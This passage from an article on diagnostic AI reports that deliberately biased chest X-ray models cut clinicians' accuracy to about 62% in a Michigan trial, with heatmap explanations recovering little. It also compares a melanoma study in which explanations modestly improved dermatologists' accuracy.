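| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions reduced accuracy to about 62%, mainly because clinicians more often diagnosed conditions that the patients did not have. Heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 lost percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to Healthcare Dive.

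Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the biased models' heatmaps in the trial focused entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the patient's condition, and that the team had expected clinicians to notice. DenseNet-121's wrong flags at Stanford and Hanoi rarely came with such an obvious clue, so clinicians would probably find them even harder to spot.

Training might help. Nearly 67% of the participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. The trial was a web survey, so clinicians might examine a heatmap more carefully when treating a real patient.

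Explanations can improve decisions when the model is generally sound. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Thirty-four improved, 20 did worse and 22 did not change. The average gain of 2.8 points is similar to the 1.5 points that heatmaps added to the standard model in the Michigan trial. Neither gain shows that a doctor could recognise a model that had learned a shortcut.
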